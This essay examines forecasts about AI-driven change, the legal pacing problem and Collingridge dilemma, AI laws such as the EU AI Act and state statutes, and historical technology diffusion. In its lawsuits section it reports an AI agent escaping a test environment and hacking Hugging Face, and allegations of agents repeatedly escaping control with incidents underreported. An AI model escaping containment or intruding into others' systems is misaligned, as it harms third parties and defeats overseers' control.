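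Hassabis is the only one who puts a number on that acceleration. In an earlier interview, quoted by The Press and Journal, he spoke only of size, saying that AI would be at least as big as the Industrial Revolution and possibly more like electricity or fire. In 2025 he said it would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes a later version in which the change takes a decade instead of a century. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would mean a hundred times as much change each year.

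He doesn't say whether that includes politics and family life. If he means only inventions and output, society could still change slowly. But the Industrial Revolution also drew families into cities and created a large class of factory workers, and ten times that much upheaval within ten years would mean that society changes quickly too. *Demis Hassabis*, a summary of his July 2025 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, suggests the broader meaning, since it applies his idea of a century's worth of change in a decade to AI's impact on society.

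### Family and daily life

Altman is most confident about daily life. In *Three Observations* he predicts that people in 2025 will mostly spend their time as they did in 2024. This is a rare dated forecast, and a very safe one, because less than eleven months of 2025 remained. His reason is that the world never changes all at once. Perhaps no invention has ever changed it that way, but governments can change daily life suddenly when they want to, as they did in March 2020 by closing schools and offices across much of the world within weeks. He adds that people will still fall in love, create families and hike in nature, which is a constancy claim like his later line about families and lakes.

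OpenAI gave a fuller reason in November 2025. It expected day-to-day life to "feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia, even with much better tools. Its evidence was the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. AI systems had passed the popular version of the test, and daily life had kept going. This is real evidence, but only about AI systems that could hold a conversation and still couldn't do most people's jobs, which gave employers no reason yet to reorganize much.

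OpenAI itself provides a better example of inertia. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman how close OpenAI was to having AI agents settle routine matters among employees and involve people only when necessary. Altman said this was very far away, probably because nobody had tried it and not because the models weren't good enough. He said people get stuck in their ways of doing things. If even AI developers are slow to change how they communicate at work, it is reasonable to expect hospitals and schools to be slow too, at least for a few years. The implications for marriage and raising children are less clear, because different forces resist change there.

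OpenAI's sentence is about how life will feel, and Altman often writes about this too. In *The Gentle Singularity* he says that living through the 2030s will probably feel impressive but manageable. He compares progress to a curve that looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, and says that people who marvel that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon start wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. All this may well be right, but it is about people getting used to change. After a few years, people can feel that life is normal even with a new job, a new kind of school and a new form of government, so these forecasts could hold even if institutions change very fast.

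This partly resolves the tension between Altman's two beliefs, that life will go on much the same and that society adapts quickly. If everything stayed the same, people would have nothing to adapt to. He seems to mean that people's basic wants will last while they find new ways to satisfy them. His reason is that people are "hard-wired" to care about other people and not very much about machines. That would apply to friendship, love and perhaps the wish for status, but not to the length of the working week or the number of children people have.

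Amodei says little about families in his section on work and meaning, although his medical forecasts would affect them more than anything in Altman's essays. He expects people to gain full control over reproduction and embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease. If people had children at thirty and lived to 150, five generations of a family could be alive at once. He concedes that screening embryos for complex traits will be controversial, and guesses that most people would support it for severe conditions. But he doesn't estimate how soon parents would accept it or say how families might change if they did. It is unclear whether he expects family life to stay the same or simply set the subject aside.

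Zuckerberg wants superintelligence to help each person "be a better friend". He also expects people's main computing device to be something like a pair of glasses that sees what they see and hears what they hear all day. Friendship would be as valuable as before, but friends would spend their time together with Meta's device listening. His remark is therefore a goal for how people should live with the company's products, and shouldn't be read as a claim that private life won't change.

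### Adapting, and Altman's worry in December 2025

Hassabis calls human beings "infinitely adaptable" and points out that our brains, which evolved for hunting and gathering, now cope with modern civilization. People had thousands of years to build that civilization, though. He is optimistic only "if we're given the time", and his comparison with the Industrial Revolution implies that people may not get much. According to Crouse, Hassabis would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and apply it to problems such as cancer, so he suspects that the technology has already arrived too soon.

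Altman had been less cautious. In June 2025 he cited the change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution as a good example of how quickly people assimilate new tools. But that December he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that he was worried about "the rate of change that's happening in the world right now". He said the world had never adopted another technology as fast as ChatGPT, which was then three years old. He wanted people to have time to adapt and give their views, and said one could imagine "us getting that wrong". He also said jobs might change over "pretty fast", whereas in 2024 he had expected most of them to change more slowly than people thought. He still had no doubt that people would find new ones.

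His company didn't slow down despite this worry. Fore reports that he had declared a "code red" the week before, to put more resources into improving ChatGPT as competition from Google and others grew. That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a company that slowed down alone would lose users to its competitors and hardly reduce the world's overall rate of change. But it means he couldn't by himself provide the time to adapt that he considers so important.

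That same week, in an essay for OpenAI's tenth anniversary, *Ten years* (2025), he wrote that "in some sense" daily life and the things people care about most will change very little. This doesn't quite contradict his remarks to Fallon, which were about how fast people take up a technology, because here he is mainly talking about what they value. But "daily life" usually includes going to work. With the qualifier "in some sense", readers can take the sentence as a forecast about how people will spend their days or as a claim that what matters to them will stay the same.

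In the same essay he writes that ten years is not very long compared with the time society usually takes to change course. He also thinks OpenAI is almost certain to build superintelligence within the next ten years. Together, these are about as clear a statement as he has made of the split between fast technology and slow society, and they read as a forecast. A month later Amodei wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring.

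## Law that trails technology: the pacing problem

Altman's view that society usually needs more than ten years to change course is easier to check for law than for most other things, because laws have dates. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the complaint that law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The standard reference is a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. The business writer Larry Downes had already put the idea in one line in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), a line that *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) quotes: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

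The pacing problem is very close to the split between fast technology and slow society, and like the chief executives' essays, it gives no figure for how fast the slow side moves. Some lawyers add that law is getting slower, because agencies have to justify each new rule at greater length and more people want a say in it. If so, the gap would widen even if technology didn't accelerate.

### The Collingridge dilemma

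In 1980 David Collingridge described a related difficulty. While a technology is new, people can control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control is slow and expensive, because companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite this dilemma without engaging with the rest of his argument, much of which is about how to escape it.

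The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma can occur separately, though the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who discusses both in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), regards the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem. A legislature that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it wouldn't know which law to pass. A legislature with perfect foresight and a five-year procedure would know what to do but do it too late, so faster procedures would help it but not the first legislature.

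The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that history refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, in which nobody can ever control a technology's risks. American regulators did clean up cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. New machines often emit familiar pollutants, which helps regulators understand the danger. In nuclear power and aviation, where the dangers are harder to calculate, engineers built in several layers of protection.

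Parson expects more trouble when the kind of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond to an invention, or when the technology is diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI arguably has all three features. He also points out that catching up late counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime can be reversed.

### Why laws take so long

Most technologies never reach a legislature's agenda. Lawmakers can deal with only a small share of problems in any session, and it often takes a disaster to make one a priority. Once they have acted, they may not return to the subject for decades. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Research soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts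 insisted that only Congress could change the rule, and Congress did not do so until 1996.

A bill that gets attention can still fail in committee or in the other chamber, or be vetoed. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later.

Agencies are often no quicker. To make a rule, a US agency usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to them, a procedure known as notice and comment. Then it may have to defend the rule in court. Courts have delays too. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged abuse of its monopoly in 2001, it noted that some of the conduct was six years old, which it thought an eternity in the computer industry. All these bodies also want evidence of harm before they act, and collecting it takes time, for the reason Collingridge gave.

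Laws can go out of date quickly if legislators write them around one technical detail. In 1990 Congress set requirements for American states that were stricter the further a state exceeded the ozone limit, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. Federal law also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and how ozone was measured against it, so the requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

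### Objections to the idea of a lag

Many legal scholars dislike the claim that law falls behind technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, argues that most inventions require no change in the law. Killing someone with a newly designed device is still murder, and existing traffic rules apply to the latest model of car. The law lags only when an invention makes an existing rule unclear or unsuitable, or causes harm that no rule adequately covers.

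Even then, a new statute may be unnecessary. A court, unlike a legislature, has to settle an unclear rule when a case depends on it, even if the facts are new. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex, a typed message sent over a wire, took effect. The rule for telephone calls differed from the rule for letters, and telex resembled both. The court chose the telephone rule because telex, like a phone call, was instantaneous, and Parliament didn't have to act.

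Courts have even changed a rule before technology required it. Land ownership traditionally extended up to the heavens, but in 1815, 88 years before the first airplane flight, a judge declined to treat a board overhanging a garden as trespass, partly because a balloonist would then be trespassing on every field he crossed. In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield likewise describes law as often far ahead of technology, though he thinks lawyers need to start building better systems now to keep up.

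In a later article, *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) objects to the metaphor of a race because it treats law and technology as if the progress of each could be measured. Nobody can say, for example, how many years behind the law of theft is. She prefers to ask which of four problems an invention causes. People may want a special law to restrict or encourage it, they may be unsure how existing rules apply to it, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or the original justification for those rules may have disappeared. A single technology can raise one of these problems in copyright and another in privacy, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the law" has kept up with it.

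Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, makes a more radical objection. If technology forced changes in the law, the same invention should cause much the same legal trouble everywhere. She cites the OncoMouse, a mouse that scientists engineered to develop cancer. The United States allowed a patent on it, having already accepted one on an engineered bacterium, and the mouse seemed like one more step. Canada's patent law had almost identical wording, yet its Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that higher animals could not be patented. So how far the law appears to lag depends partly on whether lawyers and judges regard an invention as new. Jones adds that law also shapes what engineers build, so it doesn't always follow technology.

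Some delay is also deliberate. Law can arrive too early, as it did in the litigation over silicone breast implants, when juries had to judge the implants' safety before scientists had adequate data. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that each new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established companies and discourages experiments. On this view, the general tools of the common law, which judges build up case by case, are usually enough.

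These objections show that "law can't keep up" is much too broad, but not that the delay is harmless. A judge usually acts after someone has been hurt and has sued, and Bennett Moses herself calls the common law slow and piecemeal. That is tolerable for a dispute about telex, but much less so for an accident that could kill many people at once. Judges can also disagree for a long time. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2008) noted that American and French courts had reached opposite conclusions about counterfeit goods on eBay on nearly identical facts. It argued more broadly that law is slow by design, and that this works well as long as society changes gradually.

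The OncoMouse case also supports a weaker version of the pacing problem than the one Jones attacks. The United States and Canada chose differently, but both took years to decide, and public protest in the United States led to a five-year moratorium on animal patents. Jones accepts that it is sometimes sensible to study a technology first and then ask what law it needs.

### AI laws and the models they met

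In April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3, which few people outside the field had heard of. The draft mostly classified AI systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models before the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

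The Commission got its powers to enforce those rules on August 2, 2026. As Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers took effect five years and three months after the proposal, but two of those years were a transition period the EU chose to allow. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the delay was three years and eight months.

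American states have been quicker. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. The table compares the laws with OpenAI's main models over the same period.

| Law | Became law | Application or enforcement | OpenAI's main models in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2024 | Enforcement from August 2026 | GPT-4o to the GPT-5 series |
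| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | GPT-5 series |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | GPT-5 series to GPT-6 series |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with outside audits from 2028 | GPT-5 series to GPT-6 series |

A law can stay current when a new model comes out. A duty to publish a safety plan applies to GPT-6 just as it did to GPT-5. States may have passed their laws quickly partly because the laws require plans and reports, which legislators can describe without knowing how the next model will work. A law that required a specific safety test would probably take longer to write and go out of date sooner.

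The EU's experience with its stricter rules supports this. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. The last of these rules will arrive more than seven years after the Act was proposed. Slow procedure doesn't explain the postponement, since the European Parliament adopted it in June 2026, only about seven months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

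In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. The same revision also extended the Act's restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The EU can evidently loosen one rule and tighten another within the same few months if enough politicians agree.

A law can also take effect before anyone is ready to enforce it. The Commission's new powers began less than two weeks after OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked another company, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

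### Old laws and new lawsuits

California responded to the incident much sooner than it could have through a new statute. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16, less than four months after its announcement.

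The suit rests on old and very general law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the suit's grounds as the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. California's definition of a nuisance dates from 1872. As Bennett Moses would expect, legislators could write a law that might apply to AI agents without foreseeing them.

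OpenAI disputes the case, and a spokesman said that every major AI lab faces the same challenge, that the suit seems to single out OpenAI, and that the company has worked openly to understand and fix the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If these allegations are true, even a fast regulator had trouble learning what it needed to know, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma.

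It is also unclear how well the old law fits. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted each customer the company misled, the penalty would be enormous. The state is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change the company's practices, which could matter more than the fine.

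Florida tried this before California, suing OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit's ten counts rely on a general law against deceptive trade practices and on common-law claims such as negligence. Private plaintiffs sued even earlier, in November 2025, about eighteen months after the release of the model GPT-4o. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes their seven cases over the model, some of which allege wrongful death.

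People can sue over a new technology long before courts settle how the law applies to it. Copyright law applied to AI training from the start, but the companies and many artists disagree about whether training on protected work is fair use. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that existing laws can handle many AI products much as they handle other consumer products. It also notes that Anthropic settled a record copyright case in 2025, but many suits against companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft continue. Four years after ChatGPT's release, companies may still have to wait for a firm legal answer.

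In November 2025, when Congress was considering a provision to override state AI laws, 36 state attorneys general objected that states must be free to use existing laws and to write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Amodei compares Congress to a talking tree, and Americans would have had to rely on it much more if it had overridden the states' laws.

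### A five-year statute at ten times the speed

These delays would matter more if technology sped up as much as Amodei predicts. Suppose a legislature takes five years to write a statute and bring it into effect. If technology moves ten times faster and the legislature doesn't speed up, the statute will trail by fifty years of progress at the old speed, instead of five. That would be like starting to draft a computer law in 1976, when Apple was selling its first machine as a bare circuit board, and putting it into force unchanged in 2026.

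In general, the gap equals the legal delay multiplied by the speed-up. The delay for California's lawsuit was about a third of a year, so a tenfold speed-up gives a gap of only a little over three years' worth of progress. Faster technology would therefore probably shift power from legislatures toward prosecutors, courts and executive agencies, because they can act on existing laws.

Under steady exponential growth, a fixed delay always leaves the law behind by the same ratio. If computing power doubles every two years, a law that takes five years to pass will apply to machines about 5.7 times as powerful as the ones its drafters knew, whether they began in 1980 or 2020. The ratio gets worse only if the doubling speeds up or the legislature slows down. If the doublings came ten times as often, the same delay would mean machines about 34 million times as powerful.

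*The Moral Check* (2026) describes the AI pacing problem as exponential growth in capability against linear growth in oversight, and argues that rapid development also leaves engineers too little time for moral reflection. But AI law hasn't grown in a straight line. No state in the table had such a law before September 2025, and then three passed one within ten months. A simple multiplication can't account for such bursts because it keeps the delay the same however urgent the problem becomes.

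It also assumes that legislators can't revise a bill while they are working on it, although the EU did so after ChatGPT was released. And it treats every advance as needing a legal response. If AI found ten times as many new materials, most of them would need no new statute, just as most inventions don't now. The relevant number is how many advances raise a legal question that existing law can't settle, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

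The calculation may be too optimistic because it includes only delay and not the legislature's limited capacity. With a fixed delay, the gap between law and technology stays the same size, but it keeps growing if new questions arrive faster than the legislature can deal with them. Suppose technology raises one serious new legal question a year and a legislature can deal with one a year. If technology then raises ten a year, the backlog grows by nine a year and reaches 45 after five years.

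AI might shorten the delay by helping officials draft rules or read thousands of public comments, but it could also help companies and campaigners write many more comments for officials to read. Parts of lawmaking depend on elections and bargaining, and those parts would limit the overall gain, as in Amdahl's law. Faster drafting would not have shortened the EU's two-year transition period.

Finally, the calculation applies only where people can use a technology before the law catches up. Where they need permission first, as with new medicines, a slow regulator delays the technology itself, so little gap opens between it and the law.

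### Proposals for faster law

Most proposals accept that lawmakers will make mistakes and try to make them easier to correct. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning human embryos for research, partly because neither side could rely on the status quo under a moratorium. If technology advanced ten times faster, four years would bring forty years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, so laws would have to expire much sooner. Legislators would then need to renew laws constantly, with no more time than they have now.

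A milder approach is to require regular reviews of a rule. In 1990, California ordered carmakers to start selling zero-emission cars by the 1998 model year and required officials to review the program every two years. The reviews led to repeated delays and revisions. They let officials adjust the rule as they learned what carmakers could do, but they also created uncertainty and gave companies a reason to hold out for weaker requirements.

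Legislators can also set a goal in the statute and let a faster body decide how to meet it. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than a certain amount of computing power, but the Commission can change that threshold without a new Act. More than 180 organizations have signed a voluntary code of practice for the Act's transparency rules. *Position* (2026) proposes international technical standards as a complement to AI laws, and responds to critics who fear that standards will also lag behind innovation. Delegation is faster than passing a new statute, but it gives more power to officials and technical experts whom voters can't easily remove.

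Legislators can also write laws that don't mention a particular technology. Bennett Moses doubts that this is enough, because drafters can't foresee which general words a new invention will make unsuitable. She would rather look at the whole legal system, including the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that can repair a statute later.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private companies to regulate AI developers. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these companies, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. They could probably hire experts and change their rules faster than a government agency. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would still need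 to know enough to tell when a regulator was failing. Illinois's requirement for outside audits resembles a small part of this scheme.

Collingridge emphasized the technology more than the law. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer systems that people could correct cheaply, such as many small units instead of a few huge ones. Data centers that cost billions of dollars fit this advice awkwardly, although a company can usually withdraw a faulty model much faster than a government can replace a power station.

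*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explores a more direct connection between law and technology, in which developers would design AI systems to follow legal rules and principles. When a legislature amended a law or a court reinterpreted it, the standard for the AI's behavior would change too, without a separate process for updating it. Engineers would still need a reliable way to build frequent legal changes into the systems. Existing rules might also fit badly if developers created AI very different from today's. Such an AI could follow the law perfectly while legislators were still working out what the law should be.

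## From invention to use: how long new technologies take to spread

Even an invention that needs no new law can take decades to make much difference. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's invention and its wide, productive use. It tends to be especially long for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which are useful across the economy but bring their full benefits only after people have reorganized other things around them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, cite common criteria for these technologies, including plenty of room for improvement, a wide range of uses and a tendency to make other inventions more valuable. They worry that economists apply the label too freely, to everything from waterwheels to lasers, when there may not have been that many technological revolutions. AI very likely qualifies,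 though, and the best-documented precedent is the electric motor.

### Electric motors in factories

In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that American companies had spent heavily on computers with little visible gain in productivity. The economic historian Paul David replied in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that the same thing had happened with electricity. According to History News Network's summary of his argument, the light bulb had arrived by 1879, and New York and London had power stations two years later, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity had made businesses more efficient.

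The reason lies in how factories used power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical steam-powered plant, in which one large engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory.

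Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production. The saving was therefore less than 1 percent of total costs, too little to justify tearing down a working factory.

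The big gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and move them when the work changed. Without shafts overhead, they could install traveling cranes and construct lighter buildings. Manufacturers at the turn of the century often reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

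| Year | Electric motors' share of power for factory machinery | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | Motors turn the old shafts |
| 1899 | Under 5% | Group drive in some new factories |
| 1909 | 25% | Mostly group drive |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | Group drive still common |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive in many new plants |

By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to prevail for large tools, yet group drive remained a major method through the First World War. Unit drive required five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. David and Wright consider the old factories a more important reason for the delay, since they still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. Cheap electricity from regional utilities arrived only after about 1914, thanks partly to political changes that had freed the utilities from regulation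 by individual towns. In the 1920s, good conditions for investment let firms build new plants designed around the motor.

For about three decades before 1919, productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to both labor and capital, grew by less than 1 percent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. This faster growth began 36 years after the first factory motor, and growth picked up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

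Electricity was only one of the causes. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and tried to keep experienced workers, who were more valuable in a plant where one mistake could disrupt the whole flow. The technology's benefits therefore came while immigration law and working life were changing rapidly. The long delay before them fits the picture of a slow society much better than their arrival does.

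### Adoption lags and the productivity J-curve

Measurements across many technologies, not just electricity, show long lags. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones sooner.

This lag measures roughly when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri measured the two separately and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but falling further behind in how much they used it. This is a reason to doubt Amodei's hope that half of AI's health benefits might reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10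 years of powerful AI. A new drug could be on sale in every capital by then while most patients still couldn't get it.

Reorganization also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign production around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls with it, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. Later the same 100 workers make 120 units, and productivity seems to jump, because statisticians didn't count the redesign as an investment either. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. After adjusting for uncounted investment of this kind associated with computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed.

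Productivity figures can therefore stay flat or even fall while a technology is changing an economy, but they also stay flat when the technology is changing little.

### The case that AI will take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to organizations, norms and laws. Each step has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic effects to take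 decades even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast.

Safety is one of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor see on how fast AI spreads. They surveyed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from cases doctors already knew about.

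Another limit is that much of what an organization knows isn't written down. An AI system may have to learn each firm's work separately, and firms are often unwilling to share their data. Learning from experience is also slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but developing self-driving cars took more than two decades of gradually harder tests on real roads.

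This is the best available argument that society will change slowly, and it gives little support to hopes for a compressed 21st century. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limits to apply to new knowledge that requires experiments on people, such as drug testing.

The strongest reply was *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The essay argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can use a chatbot today without asking anyone. The essay cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It also argues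 that adoption across the whole economy hardly matters at first, because the most important actors are the AI companies, the government and the military. Once the companies have superintelligence, the essay argues, they could use it to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing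 notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between this 12 percent and the 76 percent in the other survey is too big for timing to explain, so the two surveys must differ in their questions or in the doctors they sampled.

The main disagreement is about whether more capable AI will need less reorganization. An AI that worked like a skilled employee might fit into an office without much redesign, or do the redesign itself, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think the hardest obstacles to remove lie outside the technology. American air traffic control, for instance, still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious. A very capable AI could quickly design a better system, but someone would still have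 to pay for it, certify it and switch over without grounding the planes.

Each side also measures diffusion from a different starting point. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them. By that definition the gap may not have begun yet, and we can infer little about its length from the slow adoption of weaker systems. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes a related objection, that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

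In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but they still disagreed about the outcome. The *AI 2027* camp expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual improvement from year to year. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself recursively. That admission matters more now than it did in 2025, because AI has begun to speed up AI research.

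### What the data for 2025 and 2026 show

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. The share of American adults using generative AI rose from 40 percent in August 2024 to 62 percent by May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80 percent of students at one selective college had adopted it within two years of ChatGPT's release. They already owned the devices and paid nothing for the service, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and wiring.

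AI use at work seems to have grown more slowly recently. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, double the share in 2023, and noted that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI had in two. In early 2026 the figure was 43 percent, according to Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World*. These numbers may come from different surveys, so the evidence for a slowdown is tentative.

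Firms have been much slower to adopt AI than their own workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports a US Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms use AI more. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. Firms overall expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. That was probably too optimistic, since Allwork.Space's *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (2026) puts the Census figures at 17 to 20 percent through May.

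The AI Futures Project argued that if more workers than firms use AI, many people must be using it without any official decision by their employer. Management still affects adoption. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, partly because the two have different kinds of workers and firms. But adoption also depends closely on how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI.

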